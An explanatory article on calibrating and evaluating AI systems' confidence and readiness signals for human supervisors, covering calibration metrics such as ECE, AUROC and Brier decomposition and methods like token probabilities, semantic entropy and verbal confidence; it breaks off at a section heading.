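# How AI systems' confidence and readiness signals are calibrated and checked by human supervisors

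## Confidence, readiness and what makes either signal good

An AI system can output an estimate of how likely its answer or proposed action is to be right. Human supervisors use these estimates to decide what to accept, check or stop. The main tools for testing whether the estimates are reliable enough for this are statistical and come from weather forecasting.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a software engineer who asks a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads files, edits them and runs commands, to fix an error in an authentication service. Before the work starts, an agent built on the same model estimates a 72% probability of success. Partway through, the estimate is 78%. Once the patch (the proposed code change) is complete, the engineer can merge it into the product, check it first, or reject it. A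 reviewing agent estimates a 92% probability that the patch is correct, but it fails.

If the 92% is accurate, about one in twelve patches with that rating should still fail, so that failure alone does not discredit it. To judge whether the rating was reliable, the engineer needs a record of many such ratings and their outcomes.

### Two signals about two events

A confidence signal is a system's estimate of the probability that a particular output is correct. The 92% is a confidence signal because it concerns a patch that already exists. A readiness signal is a system's estimate of the probability that it will complete a given task acceptably if its supervisor lets it start, continue or finish. The supervisor is the person who may approve, correct, stop or take over from the system, here the engineer. The 72% and the 78% are readiness signals because the agents produced them before any patch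 was finished.

Kaddour and colleagues write readiness as P(IS), the "probability that I succeed":

$$P(\mathrm{IS}) = P(\text{agent}_M \text{ succeeds on } t \mid I)$$

Here *M* is the underlying model, *t* the task and *I* the information available, which grows from a bug report to a half-finished piece of work. The notation extends P(IK), the "probability that I know", which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022 for factual questions. A readiness signal, given before the work is finished, has to average over every output the system might produce, and it depends on the tools, time and permissions the system will have. A confidence signal takes the output as fixed. The two converge near the end of a task, when only submission remains, but they can still differ if "acceptable" requires more than "correct". For example, an agent may write a correct patch but delete a colleague's work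 in the process.

A system can have a usable signal of one kind but not the other. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) uses AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare the estimates models gave before and after solving a problem. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, and 0.5 is chance. In mathematics, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.50 before solving and 0.79 after, so by this measure it had a confidence signal but no readiness signal.

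In the reverse case, a readiness signal stands in for a confidence signal. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with 100,000 questions of random difficulty and ten answers to each. The estimator output the chance of success implied by a question's difficulty, without looking at the answer, and still reached an AUROC of 0.83. A supervisor could use it to identify risky tasks, but not to tell a working patch from a broken one for the same bug, because both would get the same number. Kaddour and colleagues found a weak tendency in this direction among real coding agents, where estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than a reviewer's estimates afterwards.

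### Calibration, discrimination and faithfulness

Suppose three systems each estimate the probability of success for the same 100 coding tasks, 70 of which succeed. System A gives every task 70%. System B gives 90% to 60 tasks, of which 54 succeed, and 40% to the other 40, of which 16 succeed. System C divides the tasks into the same two groups as B, but gives 100% to the first group and 80% to the second.

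A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the tasks it gives an 80% chance of success should succeed. A and B are calibrated. C is not, because its "100%" tasks succeed 90% of the time and its "80%" tasks only 40%. C is also overconfident, meaning its mean stated probability (92%) exceeds its success rate (70%).

Discrimination is how well a signal separates cases that turn out right from cases that turn out wrong. A's numbers have none, so a supervisor with time to check 40 patches has to choose them arbitrarily and catches 12 of the 30 failures on average. With B's numbers, the supervisor checks the 40 low-rated patches and catches 24. The supervisor would pick the same 40 patches with C's numbers if using only their order.

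C is more informative than A, but its scale is wrong, so a supervisor who takes its values literally can lose more time than one who uses A. Suppose that checking a patch takes one hour and always reveals any fault, while merging a faulty patch leads to four hours of repair. Merging then takes less time on average than checking whenever the probability of success is above 75%. Under A, the supervisor checks everything, which takes 100 hours. Under B, the supervisor merges 60 patches, six of them faulty, and checks the other 40, for a total of 64 hours. Under C, every patch is rated above 75%, so the supervisor merges them all, including the 30 faulty ones, and spends 120 hours on repairs. The supervisor can correct this by recalibrating C, reading its 100% as 90% and its 80% as 40%, but that requires past tasks with known outcomes.

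Both patterns occur in practice. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that recalibration made the probabilities much more accurate, but almost no better than predicting the overall pass rate every time, like System A's. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which studied models that detect vulnerabilities and predict defects in code, found signals that helped to rank cases but were unsafe to read as probabilities, like System C's.

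Faithfulness is agreement between the confidence a model states and the uncertainty it carries internally. Outcomes do not enter into it. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, put the contrast this way: avoiding factual error requires a match between the output and the external world, whereas faithfulness requires a match between the output and the model's internal state. To measure it, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, split a response into its assertions. For each assertion *Aₙ* they sampled 20 further responses to the same question and took the share consistent with it as the internal confidence, conf. A second model rated how decisively the wording put the assertion across, dec, from 0 to 1. The score for a response with *N* assertions is

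$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} |\mathrm{dec}(A_n) - \mathrm{conf}(A_n)|$$

Suppose that A, B and C all run on one model, whose repeated attempts agree with each other 90% of the time on the 60 tasks and 40% of the time on the other 40. If we treat the stated probabilities as dec, B gets the maximum faithfulness score of 1. A scores 0.76 because it states the same probability for both groups of tasks, so it is calibrated but unfaithful. C discriminates between the groups but is also unfaithful, with a score of 0.78. A model can also be faithful but miscalibrated. Suppose its attempts agree 95% of the time on every task and it states 95% on every task, but only 70 of the 100 succeed. It is perfectly faithful but 25 points overconfident, and its stated confidence can't be used to sort the tasks because it never varies. Yona and colleagues call errors of this sort "honest mistakes".

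So none of the three properties implies another, and measurements support this. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) found that the best-calibrated methods were not necessarily the best at identifying correct answers. For each of 16 models, Liu and colleagues correlated faithfulness with two measures of calibration error across datasets. Half of the 32 correlations were below 0.25 in absolute value. In nearly all of the rest, the models were more faithful on the datasets where their internal confidence was less accurate.

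Faithfulness is harder to pin down than the other two because nobody can measure internal uncertainty directly. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) applied three estimators to the same reasoning traces. For the model QwQ-32B on a set of very hard expert questions, average internal confidence was 0.82 when estimated from hidden states, 0.61 from token probabilities and 0.70 from repeated sampling. Any faithfulness score therefore depends on the estimator used. Wording adds another difficulty. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) point out that a model might consistently use "perhaps" when its confidence is high, which would inform readers who knew the pattern but mislead everyone else.

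"Faithful" also has a second meaning in the literature. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls an expression of confidence faithful when readers are little surprised to learn the true outcome. This meaning relates words to outcomes, so it is closer to calibration than to faithfulness as defined above.

### Three scores

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts *N* cases into *M* groups with similar stated probabilities and averages the gap between stated and observed:

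$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here |*Bₘ*| is the number of cases in group *m*, acc is their success rate and conf is their mean stated probability. A and B each have an ECE of 0. For C, the gaps are 0.10 on 60 tasks and 0.40 on the other 40, so its ECE is 0.06 + 0.16 = 0.22.

AUROC measures discrimination. With *s⁺* for the estimate on a random success and *s⁻* for the estimate on a random failure,

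$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

The example has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of one success and one failure. B scores the success higher in 54 × 24 = 1,296 of them and ties in 708. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is (1,296 + 354) / 2,100 = 0.79. C ranks the cases in the same order, so it also gets 0.79, because AUROC depends only on order. A ties on every pair and gets 0.50.

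An AUROC of 0.79 is realistic, but it is a weaker result than it sounds. Yona and colleagues cite it as the average for one established method over 30 combinations of model and task, and they cite a range of 0.70 to 0.85 for factual questions generally. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers too. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still had to withhold about 28% of them, and this loss became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

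The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability *fᵢ* and the outcome *oᵢ*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A scores 0.21, B 0.15 and C 0.22.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Let the true probability be *p* and the stated one *q*. The expected score is

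$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$
$$= q^2 - 2pq + p$$
$$= (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on *q*, so the minimum is at *q* = *p*. Plain absolute error lacks this property. When the true probability is 90%, a forecaster expects a penalty of 0.18 for stating 90% but only 0.10 for stating 100%, so the score rewards exaggeration. ECE fails differently, because a forecaster can reach zero by stating the base rate (the overall success rate) for every task, as System A does, even if it could have revealed more about individual tasks.

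Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could improve their marks by "playing the system" and predicting something other than what they expected. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the squared score to remove that incentive. His version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, twice today's scale. In his example, it rains on 3 of 10 occasions, and a forecaster who always states 30% scores 0.42. That is 0.21 on today's scale, the same as System A. Brier also warned that forecasts are not necessarily useful just because stated and observed frequencies match well, since one must also know how often the forecasts depart from the middle of the scale. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, expressed that warning as an equation.

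### What the Brier score contains

Murphy's decomposition groups the cases by stated probability. Group *k* has *nₖ* cases, stated probability *fₖ* and success rate *oₖ*, and *ō* is the success rate overall:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(f_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

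Reliability is squared calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is the spread of success rates between groups, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the tasks.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 70% on all 100 | 90% on 60, 40% on 40 | 100% on 60, 80% on 40 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
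| Resolution | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* treats reliability as the score of the forecast as issued minus its score after recalibration. For these systems, that is C minus B, or 0.22 − 0.15 = 0.07. Resolution is the score of the base-rate forecast minus that of the recalibrated one, which is A minus B, or 0.21 − 0.15 = 0.06. A supervisor can therefore turn C into B by recalibrating it, but cannot turn A into B that way. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert write in their notes on verification that statistical correction can always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution.

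The decomposition can reverse a ranking based on ECE. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared models' verbally stated confidence with agreement among their repeated answers on 842 questions. Stated confidence had a clearly better ECE, at 0.033 against 0.068. But a supervisor who chose it for that reason would have picked the signal that was worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Stated confidence stayed close to the base rate, and its resolution was 0.032, against 0.064 for agreement. Agreement therefore had the better Brier score, at 0.147 against 0.171.

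Because of the uncertainty term, Brier scores from task sets of different difficulty are not comparable. If only 5 tasks in 100 succeed, a system that states 40% every time scores 0.17, better than System A, although its confidence is 35 points too high and does not distinguish one task from another. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that, among the languages tested, the model LLaMA-3 had its worst ECE in Chinese but nearly its best non-English Brier score, because it gave fairly low confidence to answers that were mostly wrong.

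### How far to trust an ECE figure

The value of ECE depends on how the stated probabilities are grouped. A system that gives a 60% chance of success to the 60 easier tasks in the example and 85% to the 40 harder ones ranks the two sets backwards. With ten groups of equal width, its ECE is 0.36. With two groups split at 50%, all the tasks fall in the upper group, where the mean stated probability and the success rate are both 70%, so its ECE is 0.

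In real data, the choice of groups changes ECE less, but it can still affect comparisons. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a standard multiple-choice benchmark changed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 groups. The model's answers clustered on a few values such as 90, 95 and 100, so a small shift in a boundary moved many cases into a different group. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the original confidences had an ECE of 0.133 to 0.156 depending on which of five grouping rules was used, but they were worse calibrated than both recalibrated versions under all five. The choice mattered more in the data of Ghosh and colleagues, where stated confidence and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations had nearly equal ECEs with 10 groups (0.033 and 0.034) but clearly different ones with 15 (0.037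 and 0.050).

Grouping also affects the decomposition. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, showed that Murphy's three terms add up exactly to the Brier score only when each distinct stated value has its own group. Wider groups require two more terms, one for how much forecasts vary within a group and one for how that variation relates to outcomes. With few groups, the three terms alone exceeded the Brier score of their sea temperature forecasts by up to 25%.

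Small samples inflate ECE because chance gaps between stated confidence and success rate count as errors in either direction. If System B were perfectly calibrated in the long run, its measured ECE would still average about 0.04 on a fresh set of 100 tasks and about 0.004 on 10,000. An ECE of 0.04 from 100 tasks is therefore no evidence of miscalibration. Using more groups makes the problem worse because each holds fewer cases, but using fewer hides errors that cancel out. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator is guaranteed to converge on the true value of the squared version of ECE without assumptions about how success rates vary with stated confidence. Because of the same noise, the decomposition overstates how good the score could become after recalibration when it is computed from a finite record, as *Estimating reliability and resolution of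 probability forecasts* shows.

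## Ways to obtain a confidence estimate from a model

All the scores above take a system's estimates as given. Researchers obtain those estimates from language models in six main ways.

| Method | What it computes | Access needed | Cost beyond the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probability of the answer's text, given the prompt | Token probabilities | None |
| P(True) | Probability of "True" when a second prompt asks whether the answer is true | Token probabilities, or repeated sampling | One short extra call |
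| P(IK) | Output of a classifier that reads the question but no answer | Model weights, questions with known answers | Training, then almost nothing |
| Sampling agreement and semantic entropy | How far repeated answers to one question agree | Text only | Several more answers |
| Verbal confidence | A number or phrase in the model's output | Text only | A few more tokens |
| Activation classifier | Output of a classifier that reads the model's internal state at the answer | Activations, answers with known outcomes | Training, then almost nothing |

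### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer *s* to a prompt *x* is the product over its tokens:

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives a confidence estimate, but longer answers score lower regardless of their quality. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer gets 0.73 and a ten-token answer gets 0.35. Many researchers instead use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 in both cases.

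Either version measures how likely the model is to generate a particular string, not how likely the string is to be true. "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" share the probability, so each can score low even if the model would never output another city.

This problem mostly disappears when the answer is a single token from a fixed list. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave models multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, assigned the letters probabilities that were well calibrated across a wide range of subjects. But when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both became much worse, and the model was biased against choosing that option.

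### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues got a similar single-token estimate for open questions by first having the model answer. They then gave it a second prompt that repeated the question and the proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A).

Models were worse at judging their own answers than options written by people. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% for typical answers and was poorly calibrated. Adding examples with known outcomes improved calibration more than discrimination. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for code and written-out mathematics than for short answers.

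P(IK), the probability that a model knows the answer to a question, can be estimated without a proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues added a small output layer to the model and trained both on trivia questions. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were correct, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The classifier learned to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly.

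A model can often succeed at a question without knowing the answer. The researcher Owain Evans gave the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100, where a model that picks numbers at random succeeds about 75% of the time. The classifier might also learn how hard questions are in general rather than what this model knows. Kadavath and colleagues partly tested this with two models of similar ability but different training data, and found that each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's.

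P(IK) transferred unevenly to new tasks. Trained on trivia alone, it had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but 0.61 on a story-completion task. Its Brier score on story completion was 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 from always stating 50%. Adding story completion, arithmetic and coding to the training data raised the story-completion AUROC to 0.85 and improved the Brier score to 0.11.

### Agreement among repeated samples

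Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how many answers agree. This works with any model that returns text, but someone has to decide when two differently worded answers count as the same.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, addressed this with semantic entropy, which has three steps: sample several answers, group those with the same meaning, and measure the spread over the groups. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. With *c* for a group of answers,

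$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x), \qquad P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)$$

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two gives 0.33, which better reflects how little doubt there is about the city. Kuhn and colleagues grouped answers by meaning using a small language model trained to detect implication. Its judgements of whether answers meant the same were right 93% of the time on one dataset and 96% on another.

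Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version that needs no token probabilities. It replaces *P*(*c* | *x*) with the share of samples in each group. One of their questions asks for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The correct answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, but the model sometimes named a different mutant, G12D. Suppose that ten samples come out as follows:

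| Meaning | Samples | Share | −share × ln(share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| EGFR (another protein) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Semantic entropy | | | 0.90 |

With ten samples, the result can range from 0, when all have the same meaning, to ln 10 = 2.30, when each has a different meaning. If the six G12C answers came in three wordings (used three times, twice and once) and the three G12D answers in two, counting each wording separately would give 1.70.

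Agreement and semantic entropy use the same samples, but agreement gives each answer its own confidence, 0.6 for G12C and 0.1 for EGFR. Semantic entropy describes the whole set of samples, so it is 0.90 whichever answer the model finally outputs. It is also not a probability, so a supervisor needs past outcomes to translate it into one. But it distinguishes a six-to-four split between two answers (0.67) from six votes for one answer and one each for four others (1.23). Agreement gives the leading answer 0.6 in both cases.

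Yona and colleagues cite an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy. The figure comes from tests by Farquhar and colleagues, who used ten samples per question. In the same tests, entropy over exact wordings scored 0.69, P(True) scored 0.70 and a classifier trained on activations scored 0.69. The models date from 2023, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller today. Grouping answers by meaning caused some false alarms. When some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, the method put them in separate groups and flagged the answer as unreliable.

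For longer texts, the researchers split a biography into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. This multiplies the computation required. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) attributes the success of semantic entropy to this extra computation, and notes that reasoning at length before answering can improve the other signals too.

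### Verbal confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues studied this method in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) because training chat assistants on human feedback tends to make their token probabilities less well calibrated. They asked for the probability either in the same response as the answer or in a second round. In some prompts, they requested several guesses with a probability for each. In others, they offered phrases such as "almost certain", which they converted to numbers using either a survey of 123 people or the observed accuracy of each phrase.

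For the model behind ChatGPT at the time, stated probabilities were better calibrated than the comparison method, especially when the prompt asked for four guesses:

| ECE | Trivia | Science questions | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency among ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| Stated, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Stated, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

Many of the models did not expose token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them from ten samples. Stated confidence therefore outperformed a form of sampling agreement, not token probabilities read directly. On the science questions, asking for four guesses greatly reduced ECE but hardly changed how well the estimates ranked the answers, so the gain came mostly from a change in the scale of the estimates. The result also did not hold for every model. For Anthropic's Claude 1 on the same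 questions, a single stated probability had a worse ECE (0.265) than the sampled frequencies (0.216).

Later work found that models use very few distinct numbers to state their confidence. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B classify film reviews as positive or negative. It stated only eight different confidence values, and gave 95% more than half the time. That leaves a supervisor few thresholds to choose from. Setting aside the least confident 23.6% of classifications left an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest, but reaching 98% required the next available threshold, which set aside 39.7%.

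Their remedy uses the probabilities behind the printed digits. When a model writes "95", it has also assigned probabilities to the digits it did not write. The method averages over all of them:

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{tens digit} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{units digit} = d)$$

Suppose the model gives the tens digit a 70% chance of being 9, 20% of being 8 and 10% of being 7, and the units digit an 80% chance of being 5 and 20% of being 0. The estimate is then 86 + 4 = 90, while the most likely digits would give 95. The formula is an approximation because it treats the two digits as independent, although the units digit depends on the tens digit already written.

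On the film reviews, the supervisor could now reach 98% accuracy by setting aside 28.1% of them. Across four classification datasets, the average accuracy over all possible rejection rates rose from 0.713 to 0.736. AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670 and ECE fell only from 0.235 to 0.234, so the method lets the supervisor set finer thresholds but does little to improve calibration. It costs no more than ordinary verbal confidence, or about 1.7 times as much as classification alone. However, it needs token probabilities, which several major commercial interfaces do not return.

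Confidence scores that take only a few values can also distort comparisons between methods. Agreement among four samples is one such score, so it allows few thresholds. Merdjanovska and colleagues ranked it first of five methods when they drew straight lines between those thresholds, and last when they counted only thresholds that a user could choose.

A stated probability may also depend more on the claim in the prompt than on the facts. Wang and Stengel-Eskin give an example in which a model states 90% confidence that a man was born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 90% confidence that he was born in 1990. They suggest that an uncertain model tends to accept a claim because the prompt presents it. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2026) trained models to make stated confidence depend more on the answer, which substantially improved calibration without reducing task accuracy. This result does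 not show whether stated confidence reflects anything inside the model.

### Classifiers trained on activations

As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier on answers known to be right or wrong, so that it predicts from the activations whether an answer is correct. P(IK) is a special case that uses the activations at the end of the question. A classifier that uses the activations at the end of the answer can also take into account what the model wrote.

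One such classifier is SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023. Xia and colleagues compared ten methods on four datasets, and SAPLMA had the highest AUROC on three of them. But it can respond to superficial features. For one question, it gave the answer "Concave lens" a confidence of 0.07 and the equivalent answer "Concave" a confidence of 1.00, probably because it uses only the final token. Classifiers of this kind also depend on their training data. The one Farquhar and colleagues tested did worse when they trained it on one dataset and used it on another.

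A classifier trained on a model's activations may also learn which questions are difficult, something a supervisor could find out more easily in other ways. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested for this early in a model's reasoning, before any answer had appeared. Activations added little to predictions across different questions once the comparison accounted for question difficulty and token probabilities, but they could still help distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same question.

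### How the result depends on the prompt

Studies disagree about whether stated or token confidence is better, and *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) notes that the ranking varies with the model and task. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, showed that the ranking can also vary for the same answers. They gave five open models questions from four datasets and asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then kept each answer, its stated probability and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they read its token probability.

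| Average over 20 combinations of model and dataset | Stated confidence | Token probability after the bare question | Token probability after the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.702 | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| ECE | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.308 |

Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better after the bare question, but token probability did so better after the prompt that had produced the answers. The average ECE hardly changed because large shifts in both directions offset each other. The mean token probability rose from 0.149 to 0.732, turning underconfidence into overconfidence. This rise improved calibration where models were usually right and worsened it where they were usually wrong. In a typical combination, the difference in ECE between the two signals changed by 0.287, nearly as much as its original size of 0.304. The better signal switched in 8 of the 20 combinations,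 counting only statistically clear switches.

Most of the change came from the instruction, even when it did not mention confidence. Asking for a short answer was enough to remove the AUROC advantage of stated confidence. This is probably because a chat model given only a question tends to begin with a full sentence, so it assigns a low probability to a one-word answer even when that answer is correct. Kim and Kang recommend reading token probabilities under the prompt that produced the answer, and setting thresholds under that same prompt.

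They also tested verbal confidence by giving the models answers to rate, and found that the name used for an answer could affect confidence more than whether the answer was right. The models gave a correct answer in its standard form 11 points more confidence than the same answer under another accepted name. They gave a correct answer only 6 points more than a plausible wrong one, and rated the two equally in 46% of pairs.

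Xia and colleagues examined wording more broadly, with 11 models and ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence across versions that led to the same answer. For sensitivity, they sampled ten answers and measured how much more confidence differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. On science questions, the averages were:

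| Method | AUROC | Robustness to wording | Sensitivity to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| P(True) | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| P(IK) | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.21 |

High robustness is not always a good sign. P(IK) is steady because it is computed without the answer, and verbal confidence is steady partly because it hardly changes in response to anything. Methods that responded more to the answer also tended to respond more to irrelevant wording.

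Even small shifts in stated confidence can change decisions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models to re-rate the same 99 trivia answers, using prompts with equivalent meanings. Confidence changed by only 4 to 8 points on average, but 4% to 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold. If a supervisor checked everything below that threshold, the prompt's wording alone would determine whether they checked those answers.

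### When all ten samples are wrong

Suppose a model is asked ten times for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, and answers "Sydney" every time. Agreement is 100% and semantic entropy is 0, the best possible values. From these answers, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the model would say "Sydney" at least 74% of the time if asked again. More samples would make that estimate more precise, but they would not provide any evidence about what Australia's capital is.

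*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) describes the same limit in statistical terms. Semantic entropy measures how much answers vary under one given model, but not uncertainty about whether that model is right. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for errors that vary from sample to sample, which they call confabulations, and say it does not help with consistent errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) instead uses "confabulation" for errors that persist however the question is worded.

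*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent when the model's most likely answer and 15 further samples all have the same wrong meaning. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied but only 0.46 on self-consistent ones. A result below chance is expected here because a self-consistent error has the lowest possible entropy, so a correct answer can at best tie with it, and looks less reliable whenever its own samples vary. Since AUROC averages over errors, the overall value given these figures would be about 0.80 if a fifth of a model's errors were self-consistent, and 0.67 if half were.

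*Reasoning Concentrates Errors* cites a test on very hard science questions in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its samples agreed. It also reports that reasoning before answering makes errors more consistent, and that errors repeated across samples do not become rarer in larger models. In the small study by Meyer and colleagues, all three extra samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

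Token probabilities are likely to fail in the same way, because they come from the distribution that produced the ten samples. *HACK* (2025) examined wrong answers to questions that the models could answer correctly in other circumstances. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the certainty measure, one of which was semantic entropy. P(True) involves asking the same model a new question, so its estimate can reflect information that did not affect the original answer. But showing the model its other samples first would not help here, because all of them are "Sydney".

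The evidence on verbal confidence is mixed. Meyer and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for stated confidence in two models, against 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among three samples. Those figures imply that stated confidence detected much of what agreement missed. Even if stated confidence ranked the first model's other five errors perfectly, its average AUROC on the four errors with unanimous support must have been at least 0.90. The same minimum for the second model's two unanimous errors is 0.75. With so few errors, this shows only that stated confidence can separate some unanimous errors from correct answers. Kim and Kang tested smaller models, which did worse. On questions these models had answered incorrectly, they were about as confident in their own answer as in the correct one supplied by the researchers.

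P(IK) and activation classifiers have one advantage here because they are trained on whether answers were correct. If the training data for P(IK) included the Australian question, its target would be 0 because all 30 sampled answers would be wrong, however consistent they were. But a classifier can flag this kind of error on a new question only if its training data included similar mistakes, labeled using answers that someone knew to be right.

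Rewording the question can also expose some consistent errors without labels. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* distinguishes errors that disappear under at least one equivalent wording from errors that persist under all of them. Repeating one prompt cannot tell these apart. If the answer changes from "Sydney" to "Canberra" when the question is reworded, the supervisor learns that the original agreement depended on the wording. If the answer stays "Sydney" under every wording, the supervisor needs a source outside the model, such as an atlas, to find the error.

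## Whether stated confidence reflects the model's internal state

When a model writes "90%" after an answer, the number may come from an assessment of that answer, or the model may write "90%" after almost any answer. Researchers can rarely tell which from outputs alone, but in open models they can also measure and change the activations behind a rating.

### Rival accounts of the number

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, ask when a model computes the confidence it states and what that number measures. The model might compute the number on request, by going back to the question and answer, or it might assess the answer while processing it, store the result and retrieve it later. The number might simply reflect fluency, meaning how probable the answer's tokens were, or it might come from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the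 question. Only a separate evaluation could flag an error in an answer that the model generated with high probability.

| Account | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Composed on request | Changing confidence-related activations before the request has no effect on the rating |
| Computed earlier and stored | Changing activations just after the answer shifts the rating |
| Readout of fluency | Token probabilities explain most of the variation in ratings |
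| Separate evaluation | Activations after the answer predict ratings well beyond what token probabilities explain |

### Interventions on Gemma 3 27B

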